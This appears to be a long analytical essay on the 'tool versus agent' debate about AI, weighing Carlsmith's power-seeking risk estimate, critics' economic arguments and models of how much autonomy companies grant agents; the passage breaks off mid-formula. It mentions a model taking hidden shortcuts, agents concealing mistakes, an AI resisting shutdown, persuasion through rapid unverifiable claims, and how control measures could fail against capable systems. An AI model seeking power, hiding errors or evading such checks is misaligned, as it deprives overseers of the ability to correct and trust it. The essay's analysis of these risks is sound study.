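In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, a post called *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* asked readers to judge the debate. One commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern was winning in the end, because people were turning language models into agents as fast as they could. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, another commenter called both sides "fairly wrong". In this commenter's view, AI had turned out far more general than the tool camp expected, yet it was "extremely non-agentic". The commenter had expected that much general ability to require agency.

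The part about agency is now out of date, since by the start of 2026 the leading AI companies all offered agents that carry out long pieces of work. But the commenter's surprise still matters. For a few years people had very general systems that mostly answered questions, which counts against any strong claim that general ability and agency must arrive together.

Karnofsky's claim that such tools were possible has therefore held up, at least for the systems of those years. His "default picture" described the first chatbots better than it describes later products. He was also right that developers can often separate the calculation from the execution, but this helped agents as much as tools. A chatbot becomes an agent when someone connects its output to software that carries it out, much as Tallinn had warned. Karnofsky's two instructions also don't account for the many tasks that don't allow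 one complete calculation before the first action. A programming agent runs its code, reads the error message and only then works out what to do next. A person could approve every step, but the 6 minutes of review in the review-time example might then be split into 30 interruptions of 12 seconds each.

Yudkowsky's warning about turning plain English into a safe goal has held up only in part. A commenter on the 2023 post observed that a language model asked to fill a cauldron would probably do it without flooding the room, whereas older writing on AI safety had treated such requests as extremely hard to specify. Understanding ordinary requests has proved easier than Yudkowsky's 2012 reply suggested. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hidden shortcuts suggest that a model can understand what a user wants and still do something else. Yudkowsky's point about answers that people can't check doesn't depend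 on any of this, and it becomes more serious as the questions get harder.

Gwern was right that companies would want agents and would build them quickly. His argument about how general ability would arise, which he thought more important, has held up less well. He wrote that a tool can only give its "best guess on the static current dataset", and that gathering more data probably won't help much. Language models then acquired a wide range of abilities mostly by learning to predict a fixed collection of text. In a later addition to the essay, Gwern took their skill at imitating agents as support for his view because, he argued, learning by imitation is a form of reinforcement learning. If predicting text counts as reinforcement learning, it is hard to think of a training method that would have counted against him. A better defence is that developers then added training by trial and reward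 on hard, many-step problems.

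## Carlsmith's report: incentives as a premise with a probability

Gwern argued that the pressure to build agents would never go away, but he did not estimate how likely it was to prevail. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, on a team that examined the beliefs, especially about AI, behind its spending priorities. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability. One premise is that people will have strong incentives to build agents.

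### Agency in the description of the systems

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They engage in agentic planning, meaning that they make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo plans, but it models only the game of Go. A strategically aware system could work out about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

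Agency is part of this description, as it was of Omohundro's. But Omohundro made goals part of the meaning of "artificial intelligence", while Carlsmith made them part of the definition of one kind of AI. He made it a separate premise that people would want to build that kind. By "intelligence" he means a loose cluster of abilities, such as planning, learning, communicating and deducing. He says in a footnote that he does not mean achieving objectives, and that very little depends on the word.

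Planning is on that list, but including it doesn't assume that the system has goals, because Carlsmith distinguishes producing a plan from pursuing one. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is an agentic planner only if it chooses its output to promote some objective of its own.

His category of APS systems does not quite match the distinction between tools and agents. A system that can only answer questions may still be an agentic planner if it plans its answers to achieve some outcome. So a system could be an APS system even if a person approved every action it proposed.

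Carlsmith knew that some writers thought the arguments for AI risk had drifted over time. He saw some drift too, but wrote that for him the basic argument had stayed much the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and with bad objectives they might have reason to disempower humans. This is a fair defence of his own position, since he never made the conceptual claim that intelligence implies agency, but it doesn't defend writers who did.

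### Three senses of "incentive"

The second premise is that if people can build APS systems at a feasible cost, they will have strong incentives to build and deploy them. Carlsmith gives three different kinds of reasons to expect this.

The most straightforward reason is that agency is useful. Selling a product, running an experiment or winning a political fight all involve choosing actions by their likely results, in complicated settings with few chances to practice. Machines that cannot do this will leave a lot of valuable work to people. Like Gwern, Carlsmith thinks it plausible that faster AI will add to the pressure to leave people out. This is the economic-pressure reply, which is one of several supporting considerations in the report.

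Training agents may also be the easiest way to build a system that doesn't strictly need agency. Many useful tasks have little training data. The best way to automate them might be to train agents in simulated environments, where they learn to learn, and then adapt them to particular jobs. Carlsmith also observed that training a system on huge amounts of internet text makes it hard to keep the system from learning about its own situation.

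Finally, agency may arise as a byproduct. Developers might train a system on a task that doesn't look agentic, such as predicting text, and the system might start to plan internally because planning helps it predict. The developers may be unable to tell whether this has happened.

Carlsmith uses the word "incentives" for all three. In his example, people pay a lot for tables, and flammable wood is the only material for making them, or the cheapest. In his usage, there are then incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much, or more, for fire-resistant ones.

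This is a sensible way to talk when estimating risk, because a flammable table burns whatever the carpenter's reasons for making it, but it hides a difference that matters for the economic reply. When agency is useful, it is like flammability to a customer who wants firewood and is paying for that property. When agency is merely the cheapest route, the customer wants a table and gets the fire risk along with the low price. When it is a byproduct, the carpenter may have chosen the wood carefully and still not know that the table will burn.

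| Reason to expect agency | What people want | What would undermine it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is useful | Agents, or work that agents do best | Tools that do the work as well, or laws and customers that turn against agents | Adoption forecast |
| Available techniques favour it | The work, done cheaply | A cheaper method that avoids agency | Technical claim about costs, plus a forecast that developers will save money |
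| It arises as a byproduct | The work | A training method that reliably keeps planning out | Technical claim |

Only the top row is a forecast about what buyers want. Even that forecast depends partly on engineering, because most customers want a result, which may or may not take an agent to produce.

If nobody wanted agents, the usefulness reason would disappear. Developers who cared about cost might still train agents and sell them as something else, though a better technique or a safety rule could change their minds. The byproduct reason would remain even if every developer tried to avoid agency. Carlsmith's second premise therefore includes both the adoption forecast and the technical claim, and he gives them a single probability.

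Carlsmith also thought that the more useful planning was, the more likely it was to arise without anyone asking for it, because heavy training tends to find useful kinds of thinking. He placed the most weight on usefulness, and wrote that if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful for some of the tasks people want done, this would be "a substantial source of comfort". Nobody who thought that agency was part of the meaning of intelligence could say this, because discoveries about useful tasks would not change what the word means.

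### Why he stopped at 80 per cent

Carlsmith gave the incentive premise a probability of 80 per cent, and he explained his doubts. Translating languages and classifying proteins did not seem to require agentic planning, and perhaps most of the tasks that bring power would not require it either. Specialised workers often do not need a broad view of the world, and specialised machines might not either. The AI systems of 2021 mostly lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, which might indicate which kinds of system would matter economically. People might also turn to alternatives because APS systems are dangerous or might deserve moral concern.

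He was also wary of his own intuitions about what a task requires. People do many things by planning, but he thought that inferring from this that machines must plan to do them too had a poor record. Someone might have expected writing complex code or playing the strategy game *StarCraft* to take high-level planning, yet it was unclear whether the systems that did these things in 2021 were planning at all. Self-driving cars managed without much understanding of their surroundings.

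His most interesting case is a company that wants to automate its chief executive's strategic planning. It could use one system to generate plans, another to predict their effect on long-term earnings, a third to predict whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth to divide the chosen plan into smaller tasks. None of these systems is trying to raise earnings, but together they form a system that plans towards that goal.

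This example can support either side. It shows that a company can get agency without building a single agent, so a world of specialised tools may be less safe than it looks. But a modular design also lets people do some of the jobs, including the judging. Carlsmith thought this could be a useful check, but only if the human's part constrained what the whole system did. A judge who approves every plan in two seconds does not constrain it.

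The doubt about existing systems has not lasted, now that the leading companies all sell agents. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Carlsmith wrote that existing agents already met many of the conditions for the dangerous kind of agency, and that agents which met them, or nearly did, were the default path. His reasons were much the same as in 2021. Companies want AI that can run an experiment or finish a week-long coding project, and some of the relevant properties could also arise without anyone intending them. (The essay also has a section on "incentive prerequisites", but these are an AI's own reasons for seeking power and have nothing to do with markets.)

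He also conceded there that people could likely get a lot of useful intellectual work out of systems without dangerous agency. And he saw no strong argument that AIs with unlimited time horizons would be commercially useful, since many of the tasks people want done are too short to reward a grab for power. Others are longer, such as helping a company grow over five years.

The point about time horizons resembles Katja Grace's doubt about whether markets favour the kind of agent that the catastrophe argument requires. In the 2021 argument, that doubt mostly bears on the later premises. If firms want strategically aware agents with modest aims, the incentive premise is true, but those agents might never seek power over anybody. So even if the incentive premise were certain, most of the argument would still need to be established.

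### What the concession costs

Each of Carlsmith's six probabilities assumes that the premises before it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
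| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx0.051$$

or about 5 per cent. Carlsmith asked readers to hold these numbers very lightly. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ran from about 1 per cent to about 40, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood.

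In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for each premise. Raising the incentive premise to 100 per cent would bring the total only to 6.4 per cent, and raising the first premise to 100 per cent as well would bring it to 9.9, so he had probably become more worried about the later steps too. In November 2025, as he left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* that the technology such companies were building had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. That statement has no 2070 deadline and no list of premises, so it is not an exact update of the 2021 estimate.

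The sum is still useful for working out how much the argument loses when a forecast replaces the conceptual claim. Without the incentive premise, the other five multiply to 0.0642. If p is the probability of strong incentives, the total is

$$P = 0.0642\,p$$

| Probability of strong incentives | Total |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.4% |
| 80% | 5.1% |
| 40% | 2.6% |

The top row is roughly the estimate for someone who accepts the conceptual claim, because if every very capable system were an agent, there would be no need for a separate premise about whether people had reason to build agents. Even this is generous, since the conceptual claim would not establish strategic awareness. Giving up the conceptual claim and accepting Carlsmith's forecast reduces the total from 6.4 per cent to 5.1. That is a fifth of the risk, and much less than the range his own estimate covered from day to day. For someone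 who put the forecast at 95 per cent, the reduction would be only a twentieth. Critics who show that intelligence does not imply agency therefore lower the estimated risk very little, unless they can also cast serious doubt on the forecast.

The concession matters more for policy, since a law can change what people build. A policy that cut the probability of the incentives premise from 80 to 40 per cent would halve the total, to 2.6 per cent, without stopping anyone from building capable tools. Halving the probability of any of the other five premises would do the same, but incentives are among the few that a legislature could affect directly. Carlsmith thought incentives could be overcome. He pointed out that high-profile accidents had helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, that nuclear weapons had spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and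 that people had refrained from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons.

### Where the sum misleads

The calculation changes one number and holds the other five still, and the premises may not behave that way. In an appendix, Carlsmith restated the argument in three premises and left out incentives. He then lowered the probability of the alignment premise from 40 per cent to 35, explaining that without strong incentives a flawed system is less likely to look worth deploying. Taken literally, these figures imply what he thought about a world with weak incentives. If x is the probability of the alignment premise in that world, then

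$$0.35 = 0.80\times0.40 + 0.20\,x$$

and x is 0.15. The figures are too rough to bear much weight, but they show that he expected the alignment premise to depend heavily on the incentives.

A policy that halved the probability of strong incentives might not halve the risk. The risk would fall by less than half if some of it remained under weak incentives, because somebody might still build an APS system, for example out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith called his product a lower bound partly for this reason. But the risk could also fall by more than half, because incentives come in degrees. A tax or a liability rule might leave them strong but make a doubtful system less tempting to deploy, which would lower the probabilities of the later premises too.

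The effect of a rule also depends on who obeys it. If careful companies followed it and reckless ones ignored it, fewer people would build agents, but those who did would be the most likely to deploy a flawed one. Carlsmith expected less responsible actors to start using APS systems even at the risk of failure, and others to feel pressure to follow or be left behind. In the conclusion to a shorter version of the report for an Oxford University Press collection, Carlsmith wrote that "some of us" are pouring resources into building something like a second advanced species. A policy that persuaded most companies would not necessarily reach those few.

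Limits on deployment also do nothing to stop agency from arising as a byproduct. A law requiring a person to approve every action an AI took would reduce the incentive to build systems that act alone, and would limit what a system with hidden plans could do directly. But a text predictor that had begun to plan internally would comply with the law, because it only produced text for people to read, and its makers might sincerely describe it as a tool.

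Carlsmith did not say how much of his 80 per cent came from each reason, so we can only guess the size of this gap. If, for illustration, 60 of the 80 points depend on people wanting agents and the other 20 come from cases in which agency would appear anyway, a law that halved only the 60 would lower the premise's probability to 50 per cent. The total would then be about 3.2 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent if the law halved the contribution of all three reasons.

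## Critics who dispute what the market will pay for

Carlsmith gave an 80 per cent probability to the premise that people will have strong reasons to build strategic, planning systems. Several critics accept something close to this premise but argue that the agents worth buying would not try to take control, or that a company that lost control of its agents would also lose money.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, began his 2023 argument by conceding that people can build agents and that agents are useful. He did not think tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. He and a co-author, Ben Edelman, had already written about AIs that drive cars, write code and trade shares. Barak argued only that it helps to separate intelligence from agency, and that a model's intelligence grows with the computing power and data used to build it.

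Barak's reason was that a language model might take 3.6 trillion training steps, and nobody could supply that many by letting it act and waiting each time for a reward. At one action per second, the steps would take about 114,000 years. A million copies acting at once would need only six weeks, so the number alone doesn't prove his point, but somebody would then have to provide a million environments that gave useful feedback. Predicting existing text avoids the problem. Barak imagined a share-trading agent built on GPT-4 and estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computing had gone into the predictor, which he called the "intelligence forklift". In his example, developers then turned the predictor into an agent with some further training and a suitable prompt.

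A reader who took the catastrophic risk seriously answered that many people in the field already thought of these models as predictors, as Barak did, but that such a model is easy to turn into an agent and competition pushes people to do it. This is the economic-pressure reply, though Barak had never denied the economics. The reader added that enough training on prediction would eventually produce agency anyway.

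Barak's separation still matters because it means developers add most of the agency late, in steps they could inspect or leave out, but it gives no reason to think they will leave those steps out. The figure of 99.9 per cent is probably out of date, since developers now put much more effort into reinforcement learning.

### The kind of agent a buyer wants

In an essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace considers what buyers would want from those added steps. The argument for catastrophe works best for a utility maximiser, a system that scores every outcome on a single scale and always takes the action with the highest expected score. Such a system has a reason to control anything that could affect the score, which for most goals is nearly everything. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. They could agree on red cubes, but if energy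 is scarce, each has a reason to take it from the other.

No physical machine can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculation is too large. Grace calls anything that pushes towards a goal without being a perfect maximiser a pseudo-agent, and she includes people. She describes a rough spectrum that begins with an ordinary thermostat and continues with a cleverer one that also opens and closes the windows. Near the far end is a system that buys research, influences the local culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

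She is most interested in "weak pseudo-agents", her term for systems that make some result much more likely but do not look for new ways to achieve it or change themselves to pursue it more consistently. Her example is a household robot made of a huge number of rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough good rules it could keep a house tidy, but nothing in it would lead it to think about improving itself or stopping its owner from selling it.

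In Grace's account, buyers want goal-directed systems because they can state an objective and leave the strategy to the system. A weak pseudo-agent gives them some of this benefit, though less than a maximiser would. But if the risk argument is right that a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal causes disaster, then a somewhat less extreme system with a slightly wrong goal should cause smaller problems for its owner. Buyers will therefore choose a less goal-directed product. The most profitable product is goal-directed only up to the point where further usefulness isn't worth the side effects. Grace compares these buyers to employers, who often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who help the company in unforeseen ways.

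The argument cleverly borrows the other side's premise that a slightly wrong goal is dangerous, since the more dangerous it is, the worse the product. Its weakness is that the trouble has to show up early and hurt the owner. Grace concedes part of this. She expects companies to choose more agency than would be best for society, since some of the side effects will harm other people, but she sees no reason to expect a very high degree of it.

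Grace also points out that nobody has measured how strongly economic demand pushes AI towards goal-directedness, or how much goal-directedness a disaster would require. The amount required is more than a rock has and perhaps less than a perfect maximiser has. Without both quantities, we can't tell whether the push will be enough for disaster, or how soon. AI Impacts set up a page to estimate the first, *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?*, but it was still a stub when Grace last edited it in July 2024. It said that agentic systems would probably often be commercially desirable, and gave no figure. Without these measurements, the critics can't show that the push will fall short either.

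Coherence is a different force. The idea is that a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent, which would make it more like a maximiser. Grace doubts that this happens reliably. She imagines an entity that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict over oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. This gains it nothing, because its preferences are still circular.

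Defenders of the risk argument answered that the difficulty of the task matters more than the design of the system. Driving from one town to another needs no strange ideas, but a system that reliably did what all of humanity had failed to do, such as preventing every disease, would almost by definition have to find methods that nobody had thought of. Competition also makes tasks harder. An AI that places advertisements well can be enough to win an election until the other party has one too, and then it has to beat a rival AI.

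I think this is the best answer to weak pseudo-agents, because a list of household rules won't cure cancer. But it needs a further step, because an unexpected protein is a new route to a cure, and finding one doesn't involve taking control of anything. Defenders suspect that many new routes will include acquiring resources or manipulating people, but no one has measured how many.

Grace also described what the world might look like if she were right. In one version, buyers mostly want systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output, and companies easily avoid building agents. In another, AIs trade shares, direct traffic and run Walmart, but behave only "like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable". They plan and forecast, but never build nanotechnology to control people's brains. Companies now sell agents, so the first version is out of date, and those agents fit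 the second better.

### Control without approving every step

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, say much more about how companies would keep control. In 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, may transform society, but over decades and with people and institutions in charge.

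Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in keeping a human in the loop. They argue that if a person must approve every action, most of the benefit of automation disappears, so either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They accept this point, which is close to Gwern's argument about the disadvantage of waiting for people.

They disagree about what happens next, because approving every step is an extreme form of control and there are others. A company can audit a system before using it and periodically afterwards. It can monitor the system while it runs and call in a person when something unusual happens. It can give the system access only to what the job requires, make its actions reversible, or design it to pass uncertain decisions to a person. A circuit breaker can stop the system automatically when it crosses a preset limit. Regulators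 introduced circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. They let machines trade within limits set by people, without a person approving each trade.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", but a system supervised in this way is an agent. So they don't dispute the adoption forecast. They even expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI and specifying its tasks, much as factory work shifted from making things by hand to running machines.

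Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies will pay for control because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, but expect the risks to deter them. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never get as far as running anything important. They expect agents trained to maximise one measure over a long period to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings.

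The evidence on errors supports part of this argument. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested 15 models and found that 24 months of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. More accurate models still gave inconsistent results from one run to the next, did worse when a request was reworded, and often couldn't tell when they were likely to succeed. So agents make more mistakes than their best scores suggest. But the paper also notes that people are using agents in high-stakes settings, which counts against the idea that errors will prevent their use.

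### Safety races and who ends them

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that markets can reward carelessness. They list American industries in which companies competed by cutting corners on safety, including clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. The companies could do this because other people bore the consequences, and because customers and workers couldn't easily judge how safe the companies were. It ended when regulation made the companies bear the consequences themselves, through inspections, legal liability or labelling. Narayanan and Kapoor present the contrasting fortunes of the driverless-car companies Cruise and Waymo as a recent sign that a company can also lose its market through carelessness.

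Their counter-example is social media, where TikTok put pressure on its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, the market did not punish the harms, and regulators were slow to act. They explain that a crash is usually easy to trace to a faulty vehicle, while researchers still argue about how social media has affected people. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. An agent that concealed its mistakes would resemble social media. This is a serious gap in their argument, because the people most worried about AI expect concealment.

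Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly exclude military AI, whose capabilities are often secret and whose dynamics they think need a separate analysis. That limit is reasonable for an essay, but it leaves a serious gap in this dispute, because Jaan Tallinn's version of the economic-pressure reply was about rival groups, and Bengio and colleagues include competition between countries. Armies have no regulator above them that could end a race as inspectors did for the meatpackers.

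For civilian AI they expect no such race between countries, because accidents hurt the country that allows them. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and that fear of local accidents severely limited nuclear power in many places. The comparison holds as long as the harm stays local, but harm from a software agent that copied itself across borders would not. They treat that possibility as a misalignment problem and would address it mainly with ordinary defences such as better cybersecurity.

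In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the role of government in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had suggested that AI was abnormal enough to justify stopping companies from selling dangerous products. Kapoor and Narayanan name three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. An intervention with more of these marks needs a stronger justification. They argue that keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands would work for a few months at most, since freely available models soon catch up, and they prefer to strengthen society's defences.

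The essay is mostly about criminals and terrorists using AI, so its argument applies unevenly to agents. A law making companies pay for damage their own agents cause would have none of the three marks. A ban on very capable agents would be precautionary, but it would at least apply to the companies whose systems might do the damage.

Their criticism of the US government is more awkward for their own position. They write that it is bad at normal policymaking and has taken no concrete federal action even on measures both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. Yet their account of how races end depends on regulators. If that criticism is right, a race to deploy poorly supervised agents could go on for a long time before anybody stopped it.

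### Persuasion as a test

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that people can keep control of AI, partly because AI will rarely do much better than people who have AI to help them. It treats chess as an exception because calculating speed decides the game, and argues that speed is irrelevant in most areas. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and both predictions can be tested.

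*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing the prediction about persuasion. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included world championship debaters and professional canvassers, who prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. AI changed people's attitudes by about 14 percentage points compared with a control group, and the debaters changed them by 6 points less. After debaters practised against the AI with a coaching tool, the gap shrank to about 4 points.

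The researchers then made the AI reply as slowly and briefly as a human, and it did about as well as the coached debaters. Without those limits, it sent messages of around 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People could barely tell when the claims were false.

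In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. In the earlier experiments, the AI's effect on attitudes fell from about 13 points to 2 over five to ten months.

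This result doesn't refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. They had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly. Giving up part of £1 is an even smaller sacrifice. But the result damages their reasoning. They thought trained humans were already near the limit of persuasion, but the best debaters clearly lost to the AI. They also thought speed mattered in few areas, but most of the AI's advantage in this one came from speed.

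Oversight has a similar weakness. A reviewer who relies on an agent's own explanation may receive many claims quickly and have no good way to spot the false ones. The experiments used survey participants, not trained auditors, so they don't show how often this would fool a professional. Automatic limits on what an agent can do would be less vulnerable to this problem.

### How much autonomy a company would choose

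A small model shows where the two sides disagree. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let a be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, from 0 (a person approves everything) to 1 (full autonomy). The company gains 100a from the time and wages it saves, and accidents cost it 80a². Squaring a makes accident costs grow faster than autonomy, which is plausible because one unreviewed error can feed into the next unreviewed action. The company's profit is

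$$F(a)=100a-80a^2$$

Profit changes with autonomy, a, at a rate of 100 − 160a. That rate reaches zero at a = 100/160 = 0.625, so the company stops there and keeps 37.5% of actions under review, even though no law requires it to.

Now suppose that accidents also cost other people 120a². Counting everybody's gains and losses gives

$$S(a)=100a-(80+120)a^2$$

which is highest at a = 100/400 = 0.25. At the company's own choice of 0.625, it makes a profit of about 31 while other people lose about 47. Everyone taken together would be better off with no autonomy at all.

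Greater reliability widens the difference. If a better agent halves the company's own accident costs to 40a², each increase in autonomy adds 100 − 80a, which is positive up to a = 1, so the company chooses full autonomy. It keeps some review only if the coefficient on a² in its own accident costs is above 50. The table shows other variations.

| Case | What the company chooses | What is best for everyone |
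|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| A law makes the company pay half of the harm to others | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| More autonomy also wins customers from rivals, so the company gains 150a | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Reliability halves the company's own costs only | 1 | 0.31 |
| Reliability halves the harm to others as well | 1 | 0.50 |
| Reliability halves both, and the company pays half of the harm to others | 0.71 | 0.50 |

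In the case with rivals, the extra 50a is money that moves from one company to another, so the best level for everyone does not change. If every company does the same, they win no customers from each other and have more accidents.

Both sides could accept these formulas. Narayanan and Kapoor think the company's own costs are high and will stay high, and that liability and inspection can add the harm to others to those costs. In the model, a law that made the company pay for all of that harm would lower its choice to 0.25. Grace expects the costs to rise steeply as agents become more like maximisers, and she agrees that companies will go beyond the social optimum. Proponents of the economic-pressure reply expect reliability to lower the company's own costs while the harm to others stays large and mostly unpaid for.

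*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a similar model, which weighs the cost of reviewing an action against the harm it is likely to do if unreviewed. When the harm is about a third of the cost of review, the best policy leaves 78 per cent of actions unreviewed. When it is four fifths, the best policy leaves 8 per cent unreviewed, and when the harm is greater than the cost, a person should check every action. These figures are also conceptual, but they suggest why a single forecast for all agents is too crude. Within one company, an agent that books meeting rooms and one that approves loans could have very different levels of autonomy.

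### What proponents answer

One answer is that companies don't pay for all the damage they cause. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models this formally for cyberattacks. An attacker who takes over an AI agent with access to many systems can harm customers, business partners and public infrastructure. Since the company bears only part of the loss, it may deploy more AI than is best for society. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept this, and they explain past safety races the same way. They and their critics disagree about whether governments will correct the problem in time.

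*The Security Cost of Intelligence* also finds that competition may lead companies to adopt the most capable systems even when each of them, on its own, would do better with a less capable one. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the most aggressive users matter more in setting the pace than the most cautious ones. It places in the cautious group the hospitals and courts that Narayanan and Kapoor had drawn on, where old statistical methods survived for decades. Many doctors, for instance, started using chatbots without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything.

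The AI Futures Project cares most about how AI laboratories, the government and the military use AI. Laboratories face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so the barriers that slow adoption in a hospital hardly affect them. Use inside a laboratory is also deployment, so this is a strong objection to the claim that risk comes mainly from deployment and that deployment is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in its own development to keep growing gradually, so they concede that this deployment is already under way.

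Proponents also expect checks to weaken as systems improve. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) write that automating a task keeps getting cheaper, while checking the result still takes human time, much as in Gwern's review-time example. They also expect the supply of checkers to shrink. Companies that automate junior work stop training the people who would have become senior reviewers, and experts who record what they know help to train their replacements. Using one AI to check another may give false confidence, because both can miss the same errors.

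Their argument applies to audits and monitoring as well as to approval of every step, since somebody has to understand what the auditor finds. They conclude that deploying unverified agents becomes rational for a company while the harm falls on others. They don't think this is inevitable, and they recommend that companies treat verification as a main part of production. They expect verification to become a lasting advantage over competitors, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the market will pay for control.

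The AI Futures Project is less hopeful about control in the long run. It calls control an important part of any safety plan because it buys time to find something better in the early years, when AI is near human level. It grants that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But it argues that ordinary security against a much more capable system would be like sensible password habits against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Even spy agencies, which take computer security seriously, have to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy.

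The model's smooth cost curve leaves this possibility out. A company can lose no more than it owns, so a disaster that ruins it costs it about the same whether the disaster destroys one town or a whole country. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a large enough company might destroy civilisation along with itself, and treat such a concentration of power as the bigger problem. They propose decentralising, but that would also increase the number of companies that could make a reckless choice.

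### The three questions

None of these writers asserted the conceptual claim that intelligence implies agency, and Barak denies it outright. The argument Grace criticises doesn't rest on it either. That argument starts from the premise that a superhuman system is "likely" to be goal-directed, and supports this with economic value, training and coherence. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather drop the word "intelligence" and talk about power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. The AI Futures Project defends the word, but its case for danger is about what very capable systems could do and who would use them.

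If nobody deployed agents, Barak's separation of intelligence from agency would still be true. Grace's point about what buyers want would no longer apply, but her doubts about training and coherence would still matter. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of supervised agents would have no real cases to describe, and neither would the reply about aggressive adopters if the laboratories also held back.

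The critics weaken the conclusion about risk by different amounts. Barak wrote that his view did not solve the problem of safety. Grace shows a gap in the argument but thinks somebody may be able to fill it. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project bases its own conclusion mostly on a forecast about capability. In 2025 it expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to defeat the forms of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

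## RAND's model of an economy with tools and an economy with agents

In October 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, published the figure missing from the AI Impacts page. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compared a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them. In the model, the economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average. He cites Gwern's argument that agents outperform tools, and presents the comparison as a measure of the economic stakes of that debate, not as a recommendation.

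### How the model works

Sytsma used an endogenous growth model, in which technology improves because somebody does research and not at a rate fixed in advance. In the tool economy, output Y depends on capital K (machines and buildings), the number of human workers L, and the level of technology A:

$$Y=K^{0.35}\,(A\,L)^{0.65}$$

The agent economy adds M agents, each worth ω human workers:

$$Y=K^{0.35}\,[A\,(L+\omega M)]^{0.65}$$

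He let ω range from 1 to 10. To set an upper bound, he assumed that agents and people are perfect substitutes. If there were one agent for every worker and ω were 1, the economy would have twice the labour. Output would rise at once by a factor of 2^0.65, or about 57 per cent, and further as capital caught up.

Research improves technology, but ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. His verbal account of this amounts to a growth rate for technology of

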